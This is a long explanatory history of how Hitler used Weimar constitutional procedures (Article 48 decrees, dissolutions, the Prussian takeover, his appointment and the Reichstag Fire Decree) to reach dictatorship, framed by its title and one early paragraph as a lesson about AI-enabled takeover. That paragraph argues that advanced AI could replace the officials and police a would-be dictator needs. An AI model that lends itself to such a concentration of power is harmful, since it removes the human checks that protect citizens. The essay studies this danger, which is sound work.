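# Hitler's legal path to dictatorship, 1933–1934, and its lessons for safeguards against AI-enabled takeover

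## Germany's constitution and emergency rule before 1933

Adolf Hitler was appointed chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933 and became its sole ruler on 2 August 1934. His party had never won a majority in a free election. Over those eighteen months, he and his ministers dismantled a parliamentary democracy largely through its own procedures: an emergency decree that suspended basic rights, the Enabling Act that let the cabinet make law, and a series of cabinet laws. Arrests, beatings and murder accompanied these measures, and how much of the takeover was legal remains in dispute. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) attributes the Nazis' success to real popular support from late 1929, the manipulation of the democratic system by various politicians, and backroom dealing by President Paul von Hindenburg and a few right-wing allies.

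People who study AI and political power return to Hitler's rise because he needed other people at every step. A president had to sign, deputies had to vote, officials had to administer, and policemen had to make arrests. If advanced AI could do part of that work, a leader would need fewer people. An AI system designed to obey the law also offers little protection once the leader writes the law himself. Both worries depend on details of the German rules and on how politicians had used them before Hitler took office.

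### The constitution of 1919

The National Assembly passed the Weimar Republic's constitution on 31 July 1919 by 262 votes to 75. Under it, voters elected the Reichstag, the national parliament, by proportional representation for four-year terms, and the Reich president directly for seven-year terms. The Deutsches Historisches Museum in Berlin describes the president as a "substitute emperor" and a deliberate counterweight to parliament.

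The chancellor depended on both the president and the Reichstag. Under Article 53 the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor and, on the chancellor's recommendation, the ministers. Under Article 54 the chancellor needed the confidence of the Reichstag and had to resign if it withdrew that confidence by formal vote. But no article required the president to choose someone whom a majority supported, and in practice a chancellor could take office without a vote and stay until he lost one. The deputies who voted him out did not have to agree on a successor, so parties hostile to each other could combine to remove a government that none of them could replace.

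The state governments had their own chamber, the Reichsrat. It could object to a law, and the Reichstag then needed a two-thirds majority to override the objection. Prussia had about two thirds of Germany's area and population, but Article 61 capped every state at two fifths of the Reichsrat's votes.

Three more articles are central to this history. German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)* gives the wording of the last two. The first, Article 25, let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same cause, and required a general election within sixty days.

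Article 48 gave the president emergency powers. He could use the armed forces to compel a state that failed in its duties under the constitution or national law. If public order and security were in serious danger, he could take "the measures necessary for their restoration", again with troops if need be. For that purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. He had to inform the Reichstag of these measures without delay, and it could annul them by a simple majority. Under Article 50 the chancellor or the responsible minister had to countersign every decree, so the president could not act alone, but he chose the people who countersigned. Article 48 also called for a statute to settle the details, which the Reichstag never passed.

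Article 76 allowed the Reichstag to amend the constitution if two thirds of its members were present and two thirds of those present agreed. Four ninths of all members could therefore be enough to change the constitution, while any group of more than a third could block a change by staying away. Under the prevailing interpretation, any part of the constitution could be amended. By custom, the Reichstag could even pass a law that departed from the constitution without changing its text, provided the law won the same majority.

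### Enabling acts before Hitler's

An enabling act is a law by which parliament hands lawmaking to the government. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts six of them from 1919 to 1923, along with 136 emergency decrees.

The two best-known enabling acts date from the hyperinflation of late 1923. In October the Reichstag empowered the cabinet of Gustav Stresemann to take any financial, economic and social measures it thought urgent, even if they departed from basic rights. The cabinet used this power within days to set up the bank behind a new currency. But the act excluded some subjects, such as working hours and cuts to pensions, and it was to lapse when the government or its party make-up changed, or in March 1924 at the latest. It lapsed within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the coalition. In December the Reichstag passed another act for Stresemann's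 successor, Wilhelm Marx. This one forbade any departure from the constitution, required the cabinet to consult a committee of deputies before each decree, and ran for about ten weeks. Its stated justification was the "distress of people and Reich", a phrase that recurs in the official title of Hitler's Enabling Act.

By 1933 German deputies had handed over their lawmaking power several times and had got it back each time, so a request to do it again was familiar. They also had a fair idea of what a limited grant included: a subject, an end date and someone to consult.

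### Dissolution and decree

Frequent emergency decrees were not new in 1930, since 136 had been issued in the republic's first years. The change was that cabinets with no majority in the Reichstag now governed by them. The last majority coalition broke up in March 1930 over how to fund unemployment insurance, and Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party to lead a cabinet without a majority. Historians call his government and the next two "presidential cabinets" because they ruled by the president's decrees.

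The method took shape in July 1930. According to *July 1930*, an entry in Weimarer Republik e.V.'s online chronology, the Reichstag rejected Brüning's bill to cover the budget deficit on 16 July by 256 votes to 193. Brüning had Hindenburg enact it in modified form under Article 48. On 18 July the deputies used their right to annul the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag at once, and about a week later Brüning brought the decree back with small changes, when no Reichstag was sitting that could annul it. Germans voted on 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution and just inside the limit.

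The president's power to issue decrees and his power to dissolve the Reichstag each had a check. The Reichstag could repeal a decree, and a new Reichstag had to be elected within sixty days of a dissolution. But the president could defeat the first check by using both powers together. If the Reichstag repealed a decree, he could dissolve it and issue the decree again. The new Reichstag could also repeal the decree, but it then risked being dissolved too. The rule that the president could dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same cause did little to prevent this, since he could nearly always name a new cause.

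It was also unclear whether a budget gap counted as a threat to public order. The jurist Carl Schmitt held that the president could issue decrees in place of finance laws, in an opinion that Archivportal-D, a catalogue of German archives, lists among the papers of July 1930. According to *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning (July 11, 1930)*, from German History in Documents and Images, the drafters of Article 48 had expected presidents to use it only in the rarest cases.

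The September election made repealing a decree riskier, because the Nazi party had grown from 12 seats to 107 and a repeal could lead to another election. When new austerity decrees came before the Reichstag that December, the Social Democrats, still the largest party, voted against repealing them to avoid another possible dissolution, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930*. They had also won some concessions in the decrees, including relief for the unemployed from health insurance contributions. Their choice was defensible, but it left the right of repeal unused for most of Brüning's time in office.

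The yearly figures that textbooks usually give show how far lawmaking moved:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

These are conventional counts and should be treated with some caution. The website FablePool repeats both figures for 1932, but it is not a scholarly source. *Weimarer Republik* (2021), a history from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), gives a separate total that is consistent with their scale. It counts more than 60 decrees in under two years of Brüning's government, including 25 in the days of the 1931 banking crisis.

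*Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter Papen und Schleicher*, a study of the emergency plans of 1932, identifies a defining feature of the whole period from April 1930: the chancellor could govern without parliament's support but depended entirely on the president's confidence. Brüning lost that confidence in May 1932. He had just won Hindenburg a second term, but largely with Catholic and Social Democratic votes, which Hindenburg resented. He had also proposed cutting subsidies to indebted estates in the east, where Hindenburg himself owned land. Hindenburg said that he would sign no more emergency decrees, and Brüning resigned on 30 May without the Reichstag playing any part.

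His successor, Franz von Papen, had even less support, with only 37 deputies from the conservative nationalist German National People's Party behind him. On 12 September 1932 the Reichstag voted by 512 to 42 to demand the repeal of his economic decree. Papen dissolved it the same day with an order from Hindenburg, who gave as his reason the danger that the Reichstag would demand this repeal. In 1930 Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag after it had already repealed a decree.

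Under Article 43 of the constitution, two thirds of the Reichstag could call a popular vote to remove the president himself. If the voters kept him, he counted as re-elected and the Reichstag was dissolved. The democratic parties lacked a two-thirds majority because the Nazis and Communists held too many seats.

### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia, a large part of the German state, was still outside the presidential cabinets' control. The Social Democrat Otto Braun had governed it with few interruptions since 1920, and he and his interior minister Carl Severing had replaced most of the senior officials and police chiefs inherited from the monarchy. The states also did most to oppose the Nazis. Prussia and Bavaria were among those that pushed for the April 1932 ban on the SA, the party's stormtroopers, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Arnold Brecht on Heinrich Brüning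 and the National Socialists (Retrospective Account, 1967)*.

Braun's coalition lost its majority in the Prussian election of 24 April 1932. The Nazis won 36.3% of the vote and the Communists 12.8%, together enough to block any new government, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers under the state constitution. Papen then lifted the SA ban. On 17 July some 7,000 uniformed SA men marched through Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg where Communists and Social Democrats were strong. The shooting that followed between Nazis, Communists and police left 18 people dead and 285 injured.

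Papen used the bloodshed as a pretext. On 20 July Hindenburg removed the Braun government by a decree under Article 48 and named Papen Reich commissioner for Prussia. Soldiers arrested the head of a Berlin police inspectorate while his own men saluted him, and nobody fought back. Braun, who was ill in bed, received a letter of dismissal. His ministers went to court with the support of several southern states, which feared for their own autonomy.

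On 25 October, the constitutional court in Leipzig ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the power to compel a disobedient state did not apply. But it accepted that public order was in danger, so it let the commissioner exercise the Prussian ministers' powers temporarily. Braun's cabinet remained the lawful government of Prussia and kept the right to represent the state in the Reichsrat and before the Prussian parliament. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher later called the ruling grotesquely ambivalent. Braun's ministers resumed their weekly meetings, but the Reich government ignored them.

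The commissioners kept control of the police. bpb puts the force at about 50,000 men in one passage but in another calls it far larger than the army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000. Either way, it was well trained, republican in outlook and one of the republic's main armed supports. In the weeks after 20 July, Papen's deputy Franz Bracht and his staff replaced democratic police presidents, district heads and officials all over Prussia with right-wing men. From then on, a chancellor with the president's backing could control the police in most of Germany through a commissioner, whom neither the Reichstag nor the Prussian parliament could vote out. bpb judges that nothing Papen did in office helped Hitler more.

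### The Nazi party's legal course

In November 1923 Hitler led an armed coup in Munich, which collapsed within a day. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, of which he served about nine months. After his release he rebuilt the party to compete in elections. Joseph Goebbels, who ran the party in Berlin, wrote openly in 1928 that the Nazis were entering the Reichstag to fight democracy with its own weapons.

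In September 1930 three young officers stood trial before the supreme court in Leipzig for spreading Nazi ideas in the army, which the prosecution treated as preparation for high treason. The defence called Hitler as a witness on 25 September, eleven days after his party's breakthrough at the polls. He repeated under oath that the party sought power only by constitutional means. He added that once it had won power that way, it would give the state the form it thought right, and that a new court would then try the men responsible for the revolution of 1918, and heads would roll.

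Hitler's oath limited how he could take office but not what he could do afterwards. The generals and conservatives whose support he needed seem to have cared mainly about his promise not to attempt another coup. The playwright Ernst Toller, however, in an October 1930 article reprinted by bpb, attacked the common idea that Hitler should be allowed to govern because he would soon discredit himself. Toller wrote that the Nazis would gladly take power by democratic means but would never give it up when democracy required them to. He expected them to dismiss republican officials, judges and policemen overnight. He also thought that gas, tanks and bombs had advanced so far that an opposition could no longer dislodge whoever controlled the army, the police, the administration and the courts.

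Hitler was careful to observe legal formalities, even while the SA took part in the street fighting of 1932. He was stateless and therefore ineligible to run for president that spring, so a Nazi minister in the small state of Brunswick appointed him to a civil service post, which made him a citizen. He lost to Hindenburg in the second round by 36.8% to 53%.

### The elections of 1932

Germans elected two Reichstags that year. The votes and seats below come from *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*, a table in the official yearbook for 1933. The percentages are calculated from its vote totals.

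| | 31 July 1932 | 6 November 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi votes | 13.7 million (37.3%) | 11.7 million (33.1%) |
| Nazi seats | 230 | 196 |
| Communist votes | 5.3 million (14.3%) | 6.0 million (16.9%) |
| Communist seats | 89 | 100 |
| Both parties' seats | 319 of 608 | 296 of 584 |

Both times, the two parties together held more than half the seats. They would never have governed together, but they could vote down any cabinet and repeal any decree. No majority could form without one of them, so the democratic parties could not form a majority government even if they all joined it.

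After the July election, the Nazis and the Centre Party together held 305 seats, one more than half, and they discussed a coalition. In August Hitler turned down the post of vice-chancellor under Papen, and Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor. In the November election the Nazis lost two million votes and 34 seats, which left them and the Centre well short of a majority. Many democrats believed the worst was over. Hitler could no longer become chancellor through a two-party coalition, so his only remaining route was appointment by the president, as with Brüning and Papen.

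## How Hitler was appointed chancellor

President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The constitution did not require a Reichstag vote, and the Reichstag, which was due to meet the next day, did not hold one. Hindenburg had refused Hitler the office in August 1932, when the Nazi party was stronger, but by the end of January he had come to believe he had no better choice.

### Papen's plan for a state of emergency

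Unlike Brüning, Papen could not count on the Social Democrats, so he could not safely let the Reichstag meet. Kolb and Pyta's *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher* describes two ways to prevent a sitting. He could dissolve one Reichstag after another, which no government could keep up for long, or postpone the next election past the sixty-day limit, which would plainly breach the constitution.

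Papen wanted to replace the parliamentary republic with an authoritarian "New State", in which the government would no longer depend on chance majorities. An upper house, whose members the president would appoint for life, would restrain the Reichstag. On 1 December 1932 Hindenburg told Papen that he would reappoint him and support him in the coming conflict with the deputies.

The army stopped this plan. General Kurt von Schleicher, who had arranged Papen's chancellorship and served as his defence minister, did not share Papen's constitutional ambitions. Schleicher wanted to rearm Germany and hoped to recruit from the SA. On 25 and 26 November his ministry had nearly sixty officers and officials rehearse a state of emergency. They assumed a general strike and thought the Nazis might join it, because Nazis and Communists had just both supported a strike by Berlin transport workers. On 2 December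 Schleicher's aide Eugen Ott told the cabinet that the army would obey any order but hoped not to be ordered to enforce a state of emergency. Most of the ministers had already turned against Papen, and Schleicher replaced him as chancellor.

Kolb and Pyta think the officers assessed the danger honestly but overestimated it. The Social Democrats and the trade unions had prepared no strike and feared that the Communists would take one over. The Communists could not shut down the factories alone because most of their members were unemployed. Hitler was unlikely to risk a second clash with the army after his failed coup of 1923.

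### Schleicher's request and Hindenburg's refusal

Schleicher first sought support across party lines, from trade unionists and from the Nazis around Gregor Strasser, a senior party leader who favoured compromise. But Strasser resigned his party offices on 8 December, and the party held together. The Communists and Social Democrats had motions of no confidence ready for the Reichstag's next sitting on 31 January, and Schleicher lacked the votes to defeat them.

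On 16 January Schleicher proposed to his cabinet dissolving the Reichstag and postponing the election beyond the constitutional limit, which he had helped to stop Papen from doing. The ministers agreed. Schleicher wanted to stay in office for some months, until an economic recovery had weakened the extreme parties and an election could produce a Reichstag able to work with a government. He did not have a new constitution in mind.

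Schleicher's staff had already prepared for a postponement. Pyta adds that as early as September 1932, Ott had arranged for Carl Schmitt and two other law professors to defend it as a response to a state emergency. By 27 January 1933 the defence ministry had also revised its 37-page manual for military rule. Its plans allowed commanders to take control of the police from any state government that refused to cooperate, a provision probably aimed at the states under Nazi governments. Schleicher had also withdrawn the most hated parts of Papen's wage decrees, which made a general strike against him much less likely.

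A milder option, in theory, was to keep a chancellor in office after a vote of no confidence. Lawyers disagreed over whether such a vote obliged the president to dismiss the chancellor at once, and some argued that he could wait until a workable successor was available. He could also leave a defeated cabinet in office as a caretaker. But the Reichstag could still have repealed the decrees by which such a cabinet governed.

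According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *January 1933*, Hindenburg refused on 23 January to let Schleicher postpone an election past the constitutional limit, but left open whether he would dissolve the Reichstag if the election were held on time. On 28 January he refused to do that too, although the constitution permitted it, and Schleicher resigned the same day.

Otto Meissner, the president's state secretary, later recalled in a sworn statement that Hindenburg had grave doubts about whether the plan was constitutional and would not give Schleicher a "blank check" (Meissner, 1945, *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*). The doubts may have been sincere, but eight weeks earlier Hindenburg had been willing to support Papen on much the same course. Kolb and Pyta put more weight on Hindenburg's personal distrust of Schleicher and, above all, on the new option of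 a government that would include Hitler and, its sponsors thought, tame him. Landowners had meanwhile complained to Hindenburg about Schleicher's farm policy, and a scandal over misused subsidies to eastern estates had damaged the chancellor further.

Hindenburg thus refused to breach the constitution temporarily, but his lawful appointment of Hitler led to the constitution's end. His refusal does not show that he chose legality over dictatorship on principle, since he trusted Papen, but not Schleicher, with emergency powers.

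### Papen's negotiations

Papen kept the president's confidence after losing office, and he used it to bring down his successor, Schleicher. On 4 January he met Hitler at the Cologne house of the banker Kurt von Schröder and proposed a coalition between the Nazis and the German National People's Party. Both men wanted to be chancellor, and they did not settle which of them it would be. They hoped to keep the meeting secret, but a Berlin newspaper close to Schleicher reported it the next day.

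*The Nazi "Seizure" of Power* reconstructs the conversation from the participants' later and partly contradictory accounts. Hitler had reason to sound modest, and he probably repeated the assurance he had given Hindenburg in November that he wanted only the chancellorship, not total power. Hindenburg could choose the foreign and defence ministers, and the conservative experts already in the cabinet could stay. In the following weeks, Papen accepted Hitler's claim to lead the government and began to mediate between Hitler, the German National People's Party and the president's office. Kolb and Pyta suspect that Papen still hoped for his New State and are certain that wounded pride drove him.

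Alfred Hugenberg, a press magnate who led the German National People's Party, also wanted an authoritarian government in which he would hold a powerful position. He had refused to support Schleicher. He wanted Hitler's followers to support a right-wing government, but he did not want an election that might make his own party unnecessary.

Hindenburg was the hardest to persuade. According to Meissner, he hesitated until the end of January and would have preferred to bring Papen back. Papen won him over by arguing that the other right-wing ministers would limit Hitler's freedom of action, and that the Nazis might revolt if they were passed over again, which could start a civil war. General Werner von Blomberg and friends of the president, such as the landowner Elard von Oldenburg-Januschau, also pressed him to appoint Hitler.

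President Hindenburg's son and adjutant, Oskar, also eventually accepted that the Nazis had to be in the government. Late in January, he and Otto Meissner, the president's state secretary, took a taxi to the home of Joachim von Ribbentrop, a Nazi businessman, so that nobody would notice the visit. Hitler spoke to Oskar alone for about an hour. Meissner did not know what they discussed. On the way back, Oskar said only that the Nazis would have to be taken into the government.

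Meissner's testimony is open to doubt. He belonged to the circle that accepted Hitler, and he gave his statement to American investigators at Nuremberg, where the prosecution used it against Papen. Citizendium's *Otto Meissner* notes that the journalist William Shirer did not consider him completely reliable. Meissner claimed that in mid-January Hindenburg knew nothing of Papen's contact with Hitler, but the press had reported the Cologne meeting on 5 January, and the editors' introduction to his statement dates Papen's first report to the president to 9 January. His account of Papen's arguments is more credible, since it matches the cabinet that Papen later assembled.

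By 28 January Hindenburg had few options. *GERMAN CHANGES*, a Berlin press cable preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported three that Schleicher had put to him on resigning: a Hitler government with a majority in the Reichstag, a minority Hitler government tolerated by the right, or a presidential cabinet with extraordinary powers. Papen was the likely leader of a presidential cabinet, but a general had reportedly warned Hindenburg that Papen's return would mean civil war. Rumours that Schleicher was about to stage a military coup, which never took place, then hurried the coalition talks to a close.

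### The cabinet and the plan to contain Hitler

Hitler's party took three of the eleven places in the cabinet.

| Office | Holder | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | Adolf Hitler | Nazi party |
| Interior | Wilhelm Frick | Nazi party |
| No national ministry; acting interior minister of Prussia | Hermann Göring | Nazi party |
| Vice-chancellor; commissioner for Prussia | Franz von Papen | No party; conservative |
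| Economics and agriculture | Alfred Hugenberg | German National People's Party |
| Defence | Werner von Blomberg | Army |
| Foreign affairs | Konstantin von Neurath | No party; conservative |
| Finance | Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk | No party; conservative |
| Justice | Franz Gürtner | German National People's Party |
| Labour | Franz Seldte | Leader of the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league |
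| Post and transport | Paul von Eltz-Rübenach | No party; conservative |

Neurath, Schwerin von Krosigk, Gürtner and Eltz-Rübenach had all held the same offices under Schleicher, so from the outside the new government looked like another conservative presidential cabinet with some Nazis added. According to *Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler with his Cabinet*, from German History in Documents and Images, Papen believed that the cabinet's conservative majority would restrict Hitler's room for manoeuvre. He also believed that he could control Hitler as vice-chancellor. Hindenburg could dismiss Hitler at any time, as he had dismissed the three previous chancellors.

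A majority in the cabinet could vote down a bill or a draft decree, but it did not give the police their daily orders. That power went to the Nazis. Frick's ministry was responsible for internal security and the constitution at the national level, and Göring directly commanded the Prussian police, which Papen himself had taken from the Braun government.

Hitler understood the value of controlling Prussia's police during the negotiations. According to a London report in the *Hawera Star*, *NEW CABINET OF GERMANY* (1933), Papen had wanted to be both vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia. Hitler at first refused because the commissioner controlled two thirds of Germany's police and he wanted a Nazi in the post. In the settlement, Papen got the title of commissioner and Göring got the Prussian interior ministry under him. Papen was formally Göring's superior, but he had no organisation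 of his own to enforce his orders, while Göring had the Nazi Party and the SA behind him.

The defence ministry was a weaker check on Hitler than it looked. Hindenburg had chosen Blomberg as minister and could reasonably expect a general to be loyal to him, but according to Meissner, Blomberg had himself pressed for Hitler's appointment. To dismiss Hitler, Hindenburg would also have needed a replacement, and Papen and Schleicher had both recently failed as chancellor.

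### The agreement to hold new elections

Hitler demanded new elections from the beginning of the talks. He expected them to give his party a majority, so that he would no longer need Hugenberg's support in parliament. Hugenberg saw the danger and resisted. Hitler overcame Hugenberg's last doubts by promising that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result.

Hitler gave up nothing by making this promise to Hugenberg. As Ritthaler (1960) points out in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht*, everyone would soon have forgotten it if Hitler had won a majority alone. Ritthaler describes the decision to dissolve the Reichstag as Hugenberg's first defeat. Papen's coalition needed Hugenberg's party, so he had a strong bargaining position until the ministers were sworn in, but he gave it up for an assurance he could not enforce.

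The two governing parties were 46 seats short of a majority, and the Centre Party could have made up the difference. The Centre sent Hitler a list of questions, and the talks failed. Time reported that Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's leader, complained to Hindenburg that Hitler had deliberately broken them off, but Hindenburg had already signed the order dissolving the Reichstag. Hitler had good reason to want the talks to fail, since an agreement would have given the cabinet a majority and removed the case for an election.

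Hindenburg signed the decree dissolving the Reichstag on 1 February. According to JTA's *Reichstag Dissolved; Professor Cohn's Lectures Suspended; Report Helldorf to Be Police Head* (1933), Hitler and Papen requested it jointly, with the election set for 5 March. Four days earlier, Hindenburg had refused Schleicher a dissolution. Within two days of taking office, the cabinet's conservative majority had agreed to a campaign that Hitler would fight as chancellor, with his own men in charge of the police.

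### How historians divide the responsibility

Historians disagree about how much Hitler owed his appointment to the few men who arranged it and how much to the millions who had voted for him. Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), stresses that the Nazi party was in difficulty in January 1933 and holds a handful of individuals responsible for rescuing it. Ian Kershaw, in *Hitler 1889–1936: Hubris* (1998), also thinks that misjudgements by people with access to power did more to make Hitler chancellor than his own actions did. The timing supports them. If votes had decided the matter, Hitler would have become chancellor in August 1932, just after the Nazis' best result in a free election, rather than in January 1933, after their vote had fallen.

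The argument that Hitler's electoral strength brought him to power starts with Papen's and Schleicher's lack of a large popular following. This was a main reason why the army would not fight for Papen and why Schleicher courted Strasser. Hitler had a large following, and no chancellor had a realistic chance of a Reichstag majority without Nazi deputies. Benjamin Carter Hett connects the two explanations in *The Death of Democracy* (2018), arguing that conservatives turned to Hitler because they wanted to govern without the left and needed his mass support to do it.

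Hitler had too much electoral support to ignore, but nobody was obliged to make him chancellor. Kolb and Pyta accept that by the end of 1932 no workable solution within the constitution was in sight. The remaining options were a presidential dictatorship or a government that included the Nazis, which Hitler would accept only as chancellor. They argue that a dictatorship under Schleicher would probably have been temporary, since neither he nor the other generals wanted lasting military rule and German society offered no basis for it. A parliament could have returned later. This judgement is counterfactual, and it assumes that the economy would have recovered in time and that Hindenburg, who was 85, would have lived to support Schleicher. Still, Schleicher's plan left a way back to parliamentary government that would very probably be lost if Hitler were given control of the state.

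Hermann Beck's *The Fateful Alliance* (2008), a study of the conservatives and the Nazis in 1933, shows that Hitler's conservative partners badly misjudged him, because Nazis soon attacked and intimidated conservatives as well. But miscalculation explains only part of their conduct, since Papen and his allies never meant to protect the republic from Hitler. In Kolb and Pyta's view, these conservatives had seen the danger of a Nazi government earlier and ignored it in January because they were determined to end parliamentary democracy.

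## How emergency decrees suspended rights and took over the states

Two of the emergency decrees that President Hindenburg signed under Article 48 in February 1933 did the most to help Hitler take power. The first, on 4 February, covered the press and public meetings. The second came on 28 February, the day after the Reichstag fire. By 9 March, before the new Reichstag had met, Hitler's government had used the two decrees to silence much of the opposition and take control of the police in the states that the Nazis did not yet run. Officials had copied most of the wording from earlier decrees that the republic had used to defend itself.

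### The decree of 4 February

Most of the first decree, "to protect the German people", was written before Hitler took office. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) traces it to a draft that Papen's officials wrote during the Berlin transport strike of November 1932 and never used. Hindenburg signed the decree after the Communist Party had called for a general strike, according to *Takeover of power by the National Socialists* by Gedenkort Papestraße, a memorial at a former SA prison in Berlin.

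*Ordinance of the President to Protect the German Nation*, translated by Axel Tschentscher, set loosely worded conditions for restricting political activity. Police could dissolve a political meeting if participants insulted state institutions or leading officials. The authorities could ban a newspaper for the same offence, for calling a strike in a vital business, or for printing "obviously incorrect information" that might endanger vital state interests. They could also ban parties from collecting donations in public. An opposition party could hardly campaign against the government without giving the police grounds to act.

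Courts still had some part in enforcing this decree. According to the Göttingen city archive's *Schutzhaft*, police could hold people for up to three months, but only on suspicion of an offence, and prisoners could appeal to a local judge. Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, could ask a state government to ban a newspaper, and the state had to comply unless a panel of the supreme court decided otherwise.

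### Göring's orders to the Prussian police

In Prussia, Hermann Göring, the acting interior minister, was in charge of applying the decree. On 6 February another presidential decree took away the last powers that the constitutional court had left to Otto Braun's deposed cabinet. Göring could then replace police chiefs and other officials without objection from a rival government.

Göring issued two directives to the police, on 10 and 17 February. They required the police to give the SA and similar groups unqualified assistance and to crush political opponents, with firearms if necessary and regardless of the consequences, according to the prosecution's summary at the Nuremberg trial in January 1946 (transcript reproduced by the French history website PHDN). The second became known as the "shooting decree". Göring told a public meeting that every bullet from a police pistol was his bullet.

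On 22 February he announced an auxiliary police force of 50,000 men, according to Weimarer Republik's *February 1933*. He recruited them from the SA, the SS (a smaller Nazi guard force) and the Stahlhelm (a right-wing veterans' league). USHMM says the auxiliaries were armed and usually wore their own paramilitary uniforms with a white armband. Other states soon created similar forces.

The new force was about as large as the regular Prussian police, going by the lower of the two estimates of the regular force's size. Göring could give police powers to men who had been attacking the left for years, so he did not have to rely on republican policemen to do it. The regular police also had orders to help the stormtroopers, whom they might previously have arrested for assault.

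### The Reichstag fire

Shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February, a Berlin fire station received a report that the Reichstag was burning. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch radical, inside the building. He said he had set the fire alone to protest the condition of German workers. Göring and Hitler blamed the Communist Party and called the fire the start of an uprising. By about eleven o'clock, the Nazi leaders had met at the Reichstag, and an order went out to arrest all Communist deputies and party officials and to ban all Communist newspapers. The police relied at first on the decree of 4 February.

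The supreme court tried van der Lubbe that autumn with four Communists, whom it acquitted for lack of evidence. It sentenced van der Lubbe to death, although arson had not been a capital crime on the night of the fire. Hitler and Frick had wanted to impose the death penalty retroactively by emergency decree, but Hindenburg had objected. The cabinet imposed it by passing its own law on 29 March, once the Enabling Act had made the president's signature unnecessary. Van der Lubbe was beheaded in January 1934.

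Historians still disagree about whether van der Lubbe had help setting the fire, but nobody has produced firm evidence of an accomplice. Fritz Tobias, a civil servant and part-time historian, argued in *Der Spiegel* in 1959 and 1960 that van der Lubbe acted alone. He had tried to burn down other Berlin buildings in the preceding days, and he stood by his confession. Hans Mommsen, who also rejected the theory of Nazi arson, concluded that the fire surprised the Nazi leaders and that they panicked, apparently believing their own warnings of a Communist revolt.

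The case for Nazi involvement rests partly on expert testimony at the trial that one man could not have started so many fires so quickly with the materials he carried. In *Burning the Reichstag* (2014), Benjamin Carter Hett criticized Tobias for trusting former police investigators who had served in the SS, although records from 1933 contradicted their post-war accounts, and for dismissing testimony from the Nazis' victims as biased.

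In 2019 a Hanover newspaper published a sworn statement that Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, had made in 1955. Lennings said his unit drove van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and noticed smoke and a smell of burning when they arrived. If true, this would prove the SA was involved. But it is one man's account, given 22 years after the fire, and it has not been independently confirmed. Hett himself acknowledged in 2014 that most specialists thought van der Lubbe had acted alone, and Richard Evans has called the alternative a conspiracy theory. The Lennings statement is a reason to keep the question open.

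Raithel and Strenge find no evidence that anyone drafted the second decree before the fire, although some historians have argued that the government produced it too quickly to have written it afterward. Officials had a standard text from 1919 and several later versions to copy, so they could write a new decree within a day.

Whether van der Lubbe acted alone matters for judging the Nazis' guilt and how far they planned the takeover, but much less for explaining the political result. Even if he did, his arson gave Hitler the emergency he needed. Martin Broszat wrote in 1960 that the decisive event of those days was the decree, not the arson. The government needed the president and ministers to accept that a Communist uprising was imminent. It already claimed to have proof from a search of Communist Party headquarters on 23 February, which it promised to publish but never did.

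### How the cabinet agreed to the second decree

Ludwig Grauert, who ran the police department of the Prussian interior ministry, later said that he had suggested an emergency decree on the night of the fire. He apparently wanted a legal basis for the arrests. Frick presented a draft to the cabinet the next day. He said he had first thought of extending the decree of 4 February but had then modeled the draft on the decree that put the Berlin region under military rule in July 1932, when Papen deposed the Prussian government.

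The ministers discussed the draft in two meetings. According to Raithel and Strenge, they talked mainly about a clause that let the interior minister take over the powers of a state government. Vice-Chancellor Papen warned that the southern states would resist, and he proposed that the president should decide when to use it. Defence minister Blomberg thought Papen's fears were exaggerated. Papen gave way and asked only that the clause name "the Reich government" instead of the interior minister. Interior minister Frick agreed. The conservative leader Hugenberg attended both meetings, but the minutes record no contribution from him. Justice minister Gürtner asked to add more crimes to the list of penalties.

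Papen's first proposal would have kept the decision outside Hitler's cabinet. His second gave it to a cabinet with a conservative majority, which protected the states only if the conservatives would oppose Frick. Nobody in either meeting is recorded as objecting to the suspension of basic rights.

Hindenburg signed the decree that evening. His reasons are not documented. Otto Meissner, his state secretary, later defended the signature by pointing to similar decrees under Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who had been president until 1925.

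### What the Reichstag Fire Decree allowed

The decree is short. Its opening sentence gives its purpose as defence against "Communist acts of violence that endanger the state", and six sections follow. German History in Documents and Images has the full text in English (*Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*) and in the original German (*Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat*).

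Section 1 suspended all seven basic rights that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend. The government could now restrict personal liberty, free expression, the press, assembly and association. It could open letters, tap telephones, search homes and seize property beyond the usual legal limits. The suspension applied "until further notice".

Section 2 allowed the Reich government to temporarily exercise the powers of a state's highest authorities if the state failed to take the measures needed to restore public safety and order. The Reich government itself decided whether a state had failed. Section 3 required state and local authorities to obey the Reich government's orders.

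Section 4 punished anyone who disobeyed an order issued under the decree, or encouraged others to, with at least a month in prison or a fine of 150 to 15,000 reichsmarks. Disobedience that endangered lives carried heavier penalties, including death if someone died. Ministers and officials could therefore create new offences by issuing orders.

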